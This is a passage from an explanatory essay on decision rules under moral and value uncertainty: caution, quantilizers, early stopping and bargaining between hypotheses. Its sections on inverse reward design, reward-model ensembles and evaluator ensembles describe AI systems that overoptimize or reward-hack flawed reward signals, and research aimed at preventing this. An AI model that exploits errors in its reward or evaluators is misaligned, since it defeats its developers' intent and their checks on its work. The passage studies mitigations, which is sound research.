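In one of his cases, a lottery winner has 40% credence in an impartial theory, which scores a donation to a malaria charity at 1,000 and a gift to her family at 10. She has 60% credence in another theory, which scores the donation at 40 and the gift at 60. The expected values are 424 for the charity and 40 for her family. But if she supposed that the impartial theory was true, she might still care a good deal about her family, and the strength of her desires might be, say, 60 for the donation and 40 for the gift. If the strengths under the other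 theory were 20 and 70, the credence-weighted totals would be 36 for the charity and 58 for her family.

This approach also works for theories that contain no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments. The agent only has to imagine that lying is forbidden and consider how much she would then want to lie. The numbers she assigns under each theory all measure the strength of her own desires, so they share a scale.

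The philosopher Richard Bradley denies that we can meaningfully compare desires under different suppositions. Makins replies with one of Bradley's own examples. Someone can find a trip to the beach desirable if it is sunny and not at all desirable if it is rainy, and this seems to compare desires under different suppositions.

A high-stakes theory dominates under this rule only if the agent's own desires, supposing the theory is true, are equally extreme. Makins argues that rationality, in the sense of choosing effective means to one's ends, does not require such extreme desires, even if morality does. His proposal is compatible with some philosophers' view that judging an action to be right necessarily motivates a person to do it, provided other motives can outweigh the moral one. If moral judgments always override other motives, the high-stakes theory dominates again, but Makins thinks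 that anyone who believes they do should not be surprised when such a theory determines their actions.

The proposal therefore protects people to the extent that they care about things other than morality. It does not protect someone whose desires match the stakes of whichever theory she imagines to be true, and she is the conscientious agent for whom MacAskill and colleagues designed their rule. The proposal also does not prevent winner-take-all allocations. If the steward's desire for each outcome is proportional to the points it earns, all 100 units still go to kind 1.

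## Penalizing disagreement between hypotheses and limiting optimization

Rescaling stops H3 from dominating the decision when someone inflates its values, but the steward still puts all 100 units into one kind of project. The expected-value rule does not penalize disagreement among the hypotheses, whatever the scale. An agent can add such a penalty to its decision rule, or limit how hard it searches for the highest-scoring action.

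### Worst cases, variance and tails

The simplest cautious rule is maximin, or the worst-case rule, which picks the action with the highest worst-case score:

Worst-case score of a = min over i of Vi(a)

Without the compromise project, the steward's worst-case score is the smallest of the three allocations, so the best plan gives each kind a third of the units. The steward then gets 33.3 points whichever hypothesis is true.

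The sizes of the credences don't affect this plan. Suppose the steward gives 1% credence to a new hypothesis, H4, under which only projects of kind 4 have value. Kind 4 then gets a quarter of the units, as much as kind 1. Caution can therefore give an improbable view a lot of influence, just as high stakes can under the expected-value rule.

Low stakes can also increase a hypothesis's influence. If a unit of kind 3 is worth only 0.1 points under H3, the steward (without H4) must put 83.3 units into kind 3 to bring H3's score level with the others. Kinds 1 and 2 get 8.3 units each.

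A variance penalty takes the credences into account. The agent subtracts a multiple of the variance across hypotheses from the expected value:

Score of a = EV(a) − λ × Σi ci × (Vi(a) − EV(a))²

If λ is below about 0.00066, the steward still puts everything into kind 1. As λ rises, the allocation moves towards equal thirds.

This rule is seriously flawed because it penalizes good surprises as much as bad ones. Suppose one action is worth 10 points under every hypothesis. Another is worth 11 under hypotheses with half the credence and 31 under the rest. With λ at 0.2, the second action scores 1, a mean of 21 minus a penalty of 20, so the agent chooses the first, even though it is worth less under every hypothesis. The rule therefore violates unanimity, the premise of Harsanyi's theorem that is hardest to give up.

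Conditional value at risk avoids this flaw. It is the average value over the worst share s of the agent's credence:

CVaR(a) = max over t of {t − (1/s) × Σi ci × max(0, t − Vi(a))}

The best t is the value at the edge of the worst share. For example, putting everything into kind 1 scores 0 with 60% credence and 100 with 40%, so the average over the worst 90% is 0.3 × 100 / 0.9, or 33.3. Splitting the units equally between kinds 1 and 2 gives 36.1, the highest possible average for that share.

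| Rule | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.001 | 82.6 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.01 | 43.7 | 37.7 | 18.7 |
| CVaR, worst 90% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Worst case | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Conditional value at risk also limits H4's influence. If the steward considers the worst 5% of outcomes, H4's 1% credence makes up at most a fifth of that share, and kind 4 gets no units. Kind 4 gets a quarter of the units only if the share is below 4%.

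### The Lavaland experiments

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in a small grid world called Lavaland. An engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She would also want it to avoid lava, but she forgets that lava might exist. The map she has in mind is 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

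The robot assumes she probably chose a reward function that produces good behavior on the first map. That map has no lava, so her choice is equally likely whether she hates lava or loves it. The robot therefore remains very unsure about lava. It draws a sample of reward functions from its probability distribution and plans for the worst of them.

The experiment had four conditions:

- **Side effects:** the robot can recognize lava, but the engineer never considered what reward it should carry.
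- **Reward hacking:** two sensors agree on the first map, but on the test map lava looks like the target to one and like grass to the other.
- **Raw observations:** the robot sees 50 noisy numbers for each square instead of a terrain label. The engineer fits a reward function to 1,000 examples, with values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
- **Classifier:** the engineer trains a classifier to recognize the three familiar terrains and bases the reward on its output.

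The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. The cautious robot did so in fewer runs than a robot that took the written reward literally. Results with raw observations were close to those in the two simpler conditions. The classifier condition was much harder for every method, because there was a good chance the classifier would mistake at least one lava square for the target.

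The robot did better when it assumed the worst separately at each step than when it looked for the worst reward function for the whole route. Treating steps separately lets it use a different sampled function for each terrain, so it doesn't need a single function that is pessimistic about all of them.

A robot this cautious would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Asking questions can reduce this problem. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines a cautious planner with repeated questions to a human about which reward functions produce the best behavior in new environments. As the robot learns from the answers, the planner needs to be less cautious.

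### Where each hypothesis puts its zero

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that risk-averse planning depends on the zero point of each hypothesis's value scale, a weakness it shares with bounded utility. Adding a constant to every value under one hypothesis can change which hypothesis is the worst case.

Suppose we add 50 points to every plan's value under H1. The steward's worst-case plan is now to put 50 units into each of kinds 2 and 3 and none into kind 1, since every plan already scores at least 50 points under H1. H1 is the most probable hypothesis, yet it loses its whole share because of a change that doesn't affect how the plans rank under it.

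The same problem affects protection against fanaticism. In Baker's table, the fanatical theory has a credence of 0.00001 and scores the two actions at 5 and 1,000,000. An agent that judges actions by their average over the worst 5% takes the first action, because the score of 1,000,000 is outside that share. But if we subtract 1,000,000 from both of the fanatical theory's scores, the first action risks a loss of 999,995 points. Its average over the worst 5% falls to about −190, and the agent takes the second action.

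A cautious agent therefore needs a reference point that means the same thing under every hypothesis. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three. The first set the value of the robot's starting position to zero, so that a very uncertain robot would stay where it was. The second compared each route with typical behavior on the first map, and the third compared it with the other available routes. The second worked best, probably because the two maps were so similar. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

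### Blending caution with expected value

Pure caution can be as unreasonable as ignoring risk. A self-driving car that thought only about the worst cases might never merge onto a busy highway. Brown and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches in a method called BROIL:

Score of a = w × EV(a) + (1 − w) × CVaR(a)

With w at 1, the agent maximizes expected value, and with w at 0, it considers only the tail.

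In the first experiment, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing is cheaper on average than replacing them but has a small chance of being very costly, especially when the machine is old. The planner used 2,000 possible reward functions and defined the tail as the worst 1%. With w at 1, it never replaced any parts. With w at 0, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third of the machine's four stages of aging and always in the fourth. Intermediate settings greatly improved results in the tail while lowering expected value only slightly.

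The second experiment compared BROIL with existing methods for learning from demonstrations. The agent saw someone cross white squares to reach an exit, then had to choose a route in a part of the grid where the shortest one crossed red squares. The demonstration suggested that red was worse than white, but not by how much. An agent that maximized the mean reward crossed the red squares.

An older worst-case method avoided red but also tried to match how often the demonstrator had visited each kind of square. It moved so randomly that it did not always reach the exit quickly. A risk-neutral method with a similar matching rule also moved very randomly. BROIL did better than both methods on expected value and on the average of the worst 5%.

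BROIL's behavior again depended on the reference point. The most cautious agent avoided red completely when Brown and colleagues measured its performance relative to the demonstrator's, but crossed one red square when they measured total reward, because a long route over white squares might also lower that total.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movement. In one experiment, a robot had to learn trash collection from three comparisons between human demonstrations. The better demonstrations also spent more time in a white area, so the robot could easily conclude that being there was valuable in itself. A planner that used the mean reward collected 1.6 pieces of trash per episode, one that used the most likely reward collected 2.6, and the blended planner collected 8.4. In the video game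 Boxing, the blended planner averaged 23.9 points, while no other method averaged more than 1.7.

These figures make the blend look somewhat better than it is, because they come from the best value of w that the researchers tried. In the trash task, that value was 0.8, so most of the weight was on expected value. Training sometimes became unstable when w was close to zero. In a navigation task, the agent with w at 0 did worse than the one with w at 0.2 on both expected value and the tail.

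### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models can apply the same rules by training several reward models and treating each as a value hypothesis. An early study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used a larger reward model in place of human judgment. It compared the average of the five scores, the lowest score, and the average minus a variance penalty.

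When used to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses, all three methods beat a single reward model, by about 30% with clean data and up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, optimizing the average eventually made responses worse, but optimizing either of the two cautious scores did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced the decline but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

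Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five separately pretrained language models. Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining than when they differed only in later training, and both kinds beat single models. But sometimes all the members made the same mistake. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers.

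They also ran into the problem of the zero point. Reward models learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so each model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt. The lowest score is then meaningless, because it may just come from the model with the lowest constant. To address this, they trained the models to keep the two scores in each comparison close to zero on average. Even so, they found that using the lowest score worked less well than using the average, the median, or the average minus the standard deviation.

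Later work has integrated caution more closely into training. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) adds reward uncertainty to the language model's training objective. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest score in an ensemble without training separate reward models. It first adjusts each member's scores using held-out responses to the same prompt, so that the scores share a common zero.

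Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show how the three scores are related. They imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards the reward models with low scores but pays a cost for doing so. If β sets the cost, the resulting score is:

−β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r is the reward and the average is over the ensemble. The score approaches the ordinary average reward as β grows, and the lowest reward in the ensemble as β shrinks towards zero. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the score is exactly their mean minus their variance divided by 2β.

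For other distributions, the variance penalty can be much too harsh. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 1 point and two give it −1. With β at 0.1, the formula gives about −0.84, but the variance penalty gives −2.6, far below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as a default for small ensembles because they contain too little information to estimate anything more detailed.

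They also derive a formula with the opposite sign, under which uncertainty raises a response's score, by treating a response's probability of being optimal as exponential in its reward and averaging over the possible rewards. So uncertainty about rewards does not by itself require caution. The cautious formula also assumes that an adversary, or a search that behaves like one, will exploit the errors.

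### When every member makes the same mistake

If all five reward models overrate a response by 3 points, the average and the lowest score are both 3 points too high, and the variance does not change. Goodhart's curse can likewise persist under moral uncertainty because the moral hypotheses can share an error.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise. Suppose J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Then:

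Variance of the average error = σ² × [1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J]

Expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1)/J

The second formula assumes that the judges have no separate biases for a given prompt. With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, the average has 60% of one judge's error variance, so the five are equivalent to about 1.7 independent judges. Adding more judges cannot bring that share below 50%. If the correlation is 1, the judges never disagree, but averaging does not reduce their error.

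Using the scores more cleverly cannot solve this problem. The judges could give a response the same scores whether it is excellent and they are right, or it is mediocre and they all overrate it by the same amount. Every statistic computed from the scores would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires outside evidence.

Afrin and Shihab also tested several ways of combining five judges on school mathematics problems. For each of 120 test problems, the judges chose among 32 answers from a small language model that was usually wrong. Ranking answers by their average score led to a correct choice on 10.0% of the problems. Ranking them by their lowest score or with the variance penalty reached 10.8%, which is one more problem, and the best single judge reached 7.5%. A perfect judge would have reached about 37%. The weak language model limits what we can conclude, but the results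 give little reason to expect a cautious rule to do much better than a plain average when judges share most of their errors.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

In Lara Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, the agent orders an action's possible values from worst to best, u1 to un. It starts with the worst value and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

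REU = u1 + Σj≥2 r(probability of at least uj) × (uj − uj−1)

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. Baker gives Buchak's example of a cautious agent with r(p) = p². For this agent, a 50% chance of 10 points is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points instead of 5. If the steward had the same attitude, putting everything into kind 1 would be worth 16 points, and the best plan would be to split everything equally among the three kinds, which would be worth 33.3 points.

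Baker objects that high enough stakes can overcome any weight above zero, but this is only one side of a dilemma. With r(p) = p², the fanatical theory in Baker's table would need stakes of about 50 billion points, instead of about 500,000, to determine the choice.

If r is instead zero for small enough probabilities, the agent ignores them completely. It may then treat a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near-certainty of winning a penny as a free penny. Baker also cites arguments that such agents either choose options that are worse in some respect and better in none, or become vulnerable to a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Other arguments suggest that they either remain fanatical or have circular preferences.

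Baker's dilemma concerns theories on which enormous gains are possible. Risk aversion makes an agent less vulnerable to such theories when they are improbable, but more vulnerable to improbable theories on which enormous losses are possible. With r(p) = p², a disaster with a one-in-a-million probability counts almost twice as much as it does under expected utility. The worst-case rule also has both effects.

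### Quantilizers

An agent can keep its method of scoring actions but not always choose the one with the highest score. Jessica Taylor proposed one such design, the quantilizer, in 2016. It starts with a base distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as those a human would take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by expected value and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities.

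Under this design, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the probability of disaster also rises by at most that factor. This guarantee holds even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous or why the agent overrates them.

In the earlier example, an AI has a million options, 10,000 of which are disasters. It rejects all but ten of the disasters and is then certain to choose one of those ten. If the base distribution gives each remaining option the same probability, a quantilizer with q at 1% picks from the top 9,900 or so, and its chance of disaster is only about 0.1%.

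The drawback is that it also passes up the best actions. If values follow a normal distribution and the estimates are accurate, the top 1% of options average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 4.9 for the best of a million. Lowering q raises the average but weakens the protection.

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If 2% of ordinary human actions in some situation are disastrous, a limit of 100 times that probability is 200%, which rules nothing out. The factor also compounds when the agent makes a separate choice at each step. With q at 1%, two steps can make a harmful sequence 10,000 times as likely, so choosing among whole plans is safer.

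Choosing the best of n responses from a language model gives a similar guarantee, since it makes no response more than n times as likely as before. But this limit is very weak when n is 12,500, as in the experiment by Coste and colleagues.

Using a quantilizer would make the steward hedge somewhat. Suppose the base distribution is uniform over all ways of dividing the 100 units, and q is 10%. The steward then gives, on average, about 76 units to kind 1, 18 to kind 2 and 6 to kind 3. Kinds 2 and 3 get something only because the steward stops short of the best plan. A fanatical theory could still determine the ranking, but the quantilizer would rarely take an action that the base distribution made very unlikely.

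### Stopping early

Another way to limit optimization is to stop before it does harm. Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule for an agent that improves its policy step by step using an imperfect reward function. The agent needs an upper bound on how far this function could be from the true one. They measure this distance as the angle θ between the directions in which the two functions increase fastest within the set of possible policies.

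Once the agent reaches the surface of this set and has to move along it, its reward rises more slowly. If it moves at an angle φ to its preferred direction, its reward rises at cos φ times the maximum rate. The true direction could be a further θ away, so the true reward might fall once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is when cos φ drops below sin θ.

The agent should therefore stop when its reward is rising at less than sin θ times the maximum rate. If θ is 30 degrees, it stops when the rate falls below half the maximum. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, if the rate of improvement keeps falling, stopping there gives the best worst-case result across all reward functions within the limit. In their experiments on small artificial worlds, the rule always prevented the true reward from rising and then falling.

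This protection reduced the agent's reward by 10% to 44% on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The agent stops optimizing as soon as the reward under any function within the limit might start to fall, even though the reward under most of the others would usually have kept rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small, so the method works best for an agent that already has a fairly accurate reward function.

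The agent also needs an estimate of θ, which people could make by checking some of its behavior against expert judgment, for example. If the estimate is too high, the agent stops too soon and loses more reward than necessary. If it is too low, the true reward can fall as far as it would have without any stopping rule.

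## Bargaining and voting between value hypotheses

Worst-case planning made the steward divide the units, but it gave a hypothesis with 1% credence as large a share as one with 40%. An agent can instead imagine that each hypothesis has a representative, give the representatives influence in proportion to credence, and do whatever they would agree on or vote for.

### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested the best-known version of this idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an imaginary parliament in which a theory with 30% credence has 30 of 100 delegates. The delegates negotiate compromises and then vote.

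Under ordinary majority voting, the delegates of a theory with 51% credence would win every vote and have no reason to compromise. Newberry and Ord therefore suppose that the delegates expect a lottery, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small group's votes then change the odds, so the larger groups have a reason to offer it concessions. After the vote, the agent ignores the lottery and takes the option with the most votes.

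In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, in which case she should choose the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence that the welfare of pigs also matters but that of clams doesn't, which would make the linguine the best choice. She has 10% credence that all animals' welfare matters, which would make the curry best, and 20% credence in a view that only forbids pork. Under My Favourite Theory, she would choose the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

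They reach this verdict by judging how the negotiations would go, since their parliament has no formula for the outcome. We need a theory of bargaining to get definite answers.

### Nash bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, take one from economics. They leave out voting and choose the action with the highest credence-weighted product of gains:

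N(a) = (V1(a) − d1)^c1 × (V2(a) − d2)^c2 × … × (Vn(a) − dn)^cn

Here di is the value under Hi of the disagreement point, which is the outcome if the representatives fail to agree. An action is eligible only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point under every hypothesis.

John Nash proposed the unweighted product in 1950 and showed that it is the only solution that meets four conditions. First, rescaling one party's values doesn't change the outcome. Second, no available option is better than the outcome for one party and at least as good for the rest. Third, parties in identical positions get equal results. Fourth, removing an option that the parties would have rejected doesn't change the outcome.

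Suppose the steward has only the three specialized kinds of project, and the disagreement point is to fund nothing, which is worth zero under every hypothesis. If the steward puts x1, x2 and x3 units into the three kinds, the product is x1^0.40 × x2^0.35 × x3^0.25. The best plan also maximizes its logarithm:

0.40 × log x1 + 0.35 × log x2 + 0.25 × log x3

When returns are logarithmic, the expected-value rule maximizes this same sum, so the best allocations are again proportional to the credences, or 40, 35 and 25 units. But returns in this example are linear, since every unit in the right kind of project is worth one point.

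Multiplying all of H3's values by 1,000 raises every plan's product by the same factor, 1,000^0.25, so the best plan stays the same. Adding a constant to H3's values has no effect either, because it raises d3 by the same amount and cancels out. This avoids the zero-point problem that affects bounded utility and the cautious rules. A hypothesis with 1% credence that favors its own kind of project gets one unit, whether its stakes are one point or a billion.

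When the compromise project is worth 0.7 points per unit, the weighted product allocates all 100 units to it, as the expected-value rule does. The two rules differ on weaker compromises. If the project is worth only 0.39 points per unit, the expected-value rule allocates nothing to it, because kind 1 has a mean value of 0.40. The weighted product allocates about 98.4 units to the project and the other 1.6 to kind 1. With this split, the steward gives up about one point of expected value but gets at least 38 points whichever hypothesis is true.

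### Torn Up, Mining Safari and Procreation

Kaczmarek and colleagues model the representatives as traders in a market. Under their Moral Marketplace Theory, each theory's representative owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts that benefit everyone involved. If they make no contract, the result is a proportional split, which serves as the disagreement point. If several contracts are possible, they adopt the one with the highest unweighted Nash product.

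Kaczmarek and colleagues motivate the theory with three cases. In the first, Torn Up, Jane is torn between funding deworming pills and soup kitchens. She has 60% credence that a dollar does five times as much good when spent on deworming, and 40% credence that the reverse is true. If she gives d percent of her money to deworming, the expected value is 260 + 0.8d, so maximizing expected value means giving everything to deworming. In the market, neither representative has anything to offer the other, so Jane gives 60% of her money to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. Splitting is attractive here partly because neither charity helps or hinders the other. Some large donors already do something similar. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which has divided its money among several "worldviews".

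Mining Safari, the case of the flooding mineshafts, shows why an agent cannot always literally split its resources between theories. The agent gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view, which counts all the animals equally, and Shelly Kagan's, which gives a canary a quarter of a giraffe's value.

| Action | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
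| Leave both shafts open | 16 | 8 |
| Split the bricks | 0 | 0 |

Since half a pile of bricks is worse than useless, Kaczmarek and colleagues instead give each representative a lottery ticket, whose chance of winning the right to decide equals the agent's credence in that representative's theory. If they make no agreement, Singer's representative expects 15 points from the lottery and Kagan's expects 7.5. Leaving both shafts open would give them 16 and 8, so they agree to do that whoever wins. If both theories' points are on the same scale, the expected-value rule instead saves the canaries, which scores 12.5 points against 12 for leaving both shafts open.

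In the Procreation example, a donor gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, which favors a fertility charity, and to anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong and favors a contraception charity. Malaria nets have some value under both theories. Let f, c and m be the shares of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. The split is worth 10f − 10c + 3m under total utilitarianism and −10f + 10c + 3m under anti-natalism.

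Each representative does better by funding its own favorite charity, whatever the other does. If both do so, the charities cancel each other out and the money achieves nothing under either theory. If the representatives can make a binding contract, they put all the money into malaria nets, which is worth 3 points to each.

The expected-value rule also chooses the nets at equal credences, but it switches entirely to fertility once the donor's credence in total utilitarianism is above 65%. The market result changes more gradually. At 70% credence, the representatives would agree to put about 34% into fertility and 66% into nets, because both prefer this split to spending their shares separately.

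Some choices allow no compromise. Suppose the agent has 10% credence that it should push a man in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90% credence that doing so would be wrong. With lottery tickets, the agent has a 10% chance of pushing him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. They offer a second version of the theory, in which the agent takes whichever action is most likely to win the lottery. The agent then leaves the man alone, but acts as if it were certain of the more probable hypothesis.

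### Trolley problems for learning agents

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tested three decision rules in small grid worlds. In the basic problem, a trolley will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch that sends it toward one person instead. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, so flipping the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so flipping the switch still scores −1 but doing nothing scores 0.

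Maximizing expected choiceworthiness makes the agent's behavior depend on an arbitrary choice of units. With five people on the track, the agent should flip the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20%. Multiplying the deontological scores by ten raises the threshold to about 71%, although deontology still ranks the options the same way.

The second rule, Nash voting, gives each theory a separate voter trained by reinforcement learning. Every voter has the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and the rule multiplies each voter's votes by the agent's credence in that voter's theory. Unlike in Nash bargaining, the voters compete and cannot make contracts.

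Under Nash voting in a single trolley problem, both voters spent their whole budgets, so the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two problems in a row without knowing the stakes of the second, the voters saved some of their budgets if the first problem was relatively minor, so the stakes affected the outcome.

Nash voting also failed to compromise. In another world, the agent could push a large man onto the track (−1 for utilitarianism, −4 for deontology), divert the trolley toward two people (−2 and −1) or do nothing (−X and 0). Diverting the trolley is a natural compromise when X is large, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artifacts. It sometimes chose to divert the trolley when the voters trained without knowing which theory they would face, which suggests that tactical voting was part of the problem.

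Variance voting, the third rule, rescales each theory's values by their variance and weights them by the agent's credence in that theory. It chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close. It also responded to the stakes. Because it averages the variance over all the situations the agent meets, a dilemma with ten people on the track carries more weight than one with two.

It failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. The agent never took this action, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously flipped the switch. The utilitarian scores now had a much larger variance, so rescaling shrank the difference between the other two options. If we normalize over these three actions with five people on the track, the agent needs about 89% credence in utilitarianism to flip the switch,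 compared with 50% without the doomsday action. Removing actions that every theory rejects would solve this case, but the problem would return if the agent had a tiny credence in a third theory that favored doomsday.

A further experiment showed an error that can arise when each theory's values are calculated as if that theory will control later decisions. To push the large man, the agent first had to lie to a guard. The lie itself doesn't matter under utilitarianism but is wrong under deontology. With a standard learning method, the agent often lied and then did not push, which is pointless under both theories. This happened because the utilitarian value of lying included the benefit of a push that deontology would then block. Training the values on the actions the agent took mostly removed the error.

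These experiments illustrate the mechanisms better than they measure how common the failures are. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, and Nash voting often did not stabilize, so they sometimes had to judge which stage of training best represented its result.

### Later work on artificial agents

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) replaces credences with a ranking of theories that allows ties. For each way a plan could turn out, the planner checks for objections, which arise when another plan was foreseeably better according to some theory. It chooses the plan with the lowest total of objections, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

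In the test case, Hal needs insulin and could take some from Carla, who may need it herself. Ranking a theory concerned with Hal's survival equally with one concerned with Carla's did not produce a compromise. The planner chose a plan with the same expected values as when Hal's theory ranked first.

The bargaining rules satisfy the weak Pareto principle, which means they never choose an action if another is better under every hypothesis. In *Accounting for Context*, Jazon Szabo and Sanjay Modgil argue that an artificial agent may sometimes have good reason to violate this principle. They propose that an agent adjust its credence in a theory separately for each action, according to how well the theory works in the circumstances. For example, a robot with little computing power should give a theory less weight for actions where the theory relies on difficult predictions.

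Their robot can save either a stock of insulin in the left-hand room of a burning hospital or a patient in the right-hand room. The insulin will save many lives if a military blockade continues, but it is hard to predict whether it will. The robot starts with 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, and 40% in a two-level theory, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences. The two-level theory has a rule about saving people in danger, so its score for the right-hand room doesn't depend on a prediction.

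| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.60 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level theory | 0.40 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

The left-hand room is better under both theories, but the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of rules, including the expected-value rule, can produce such reversals if the credences can vary freely with context.

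They compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when we combine the groups. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had a lower overall admission rate than men, although in most departments they did about as well or better. This happened because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The comparison seems to count against their conclusion. The overall rate at Berkeley was misleading because it mixed different sets of applications, and the robot's two averages likewise use different mixtures of theories. If the robot doubts its prediction about the blockade, it can lower the score each theory gives to saving the insulin. This might reverse the theories' own rankings, so the robot could go right without overruling them both.

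### What happens if the representatives disagree

Human negotiators can often predict what will happen if their talks fail. The representatives of value hypotheses are imaginary, so there may be no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several options for this outcome, called the disagreement point, including doing nothing, following one theory chosen by lottery, and an imaginary outcome that has the lowest available value under every theory.

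The choice of disagreement point affects the result. When the compromise project was worth 0.39 points per unit, a disagreement point of zero gave it 98.4 units. If we keep the weighted product but use the proportional split as the disagreement point, the compromise gets about 76.5 units, kind 1 gets 14.5 and kind 2 gets 9.0. The representatives of H1 and H2 now have more to give up in a deal, so they can demand better terms.

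A badly chosen disagreement point can also let a useless option change the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, who awards charitable grants and is unsure whether utilitarianism should count all species or only humans.

| Proposal | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
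| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah's credences are equal, and the disagreement point gives each theory its lowest score among the proposals. He funds the disease program if the rat experiments are not among the proposals. Adding them lowers the all-species theory's disagreement value from 10 to −50, and he gives out cash instead, even though nobody would ever fund the experiments.

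Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by using the lowest scores among options on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat experiments. They point out, though, that an agent that normalizes theories by variance could make the same correction, so the example does not favor bargaining. Kaczmarek and colleagues have a more principled answer when the agent is dividing resources, because ownership determines what happens if there is no deal. Their answer is less natural when there is nothing to own, as in the trolley case.

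### Counting theories and weighing stakes

My Favourite Theory can change its verdict when someone divides a theory into variants. The credence-weighted product does not have this problem, because if two variants agree about every option, their factors combine into a single factor whose exponent is the sum of their credences.

The unweighted product that Kaczmarek and colleagues use is more sensitive to how theories are divided. Suppose the donor in Procreation divides total utilitarianism into ten identical versions with 5% credence each. Together they are still allotted half the money, but the product now contains ten utilitarian factors and one anti-natalist factor, so about 17% of the money moves from malaria nets to fertility. Raising each factor to the power of its theory's credence would correct this.

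Voting rules can have a similar flaw. Ecoffet and Lehman consider a system in which a theory's budget equals its credence and the strength of its vote is the square root of what it spends. Utilitarianism with 60% credence beats deontology with 40%, by 0.77 to 0.63. If deontology splits into two versions with 20% each, their combined vote is 0.89 and they win. Giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence avoids this problem when the versions vote alike.

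A more serious objection is that bargaining responds too weakly to real differences in stakes. In Baker's example of the lie, the agent has one-third credence in Kantian ethics, under which the choice matters far more. With only two options there is nothing to trade, so the agent tells the truth with probability one-third, or lies if it takes the more probable action.

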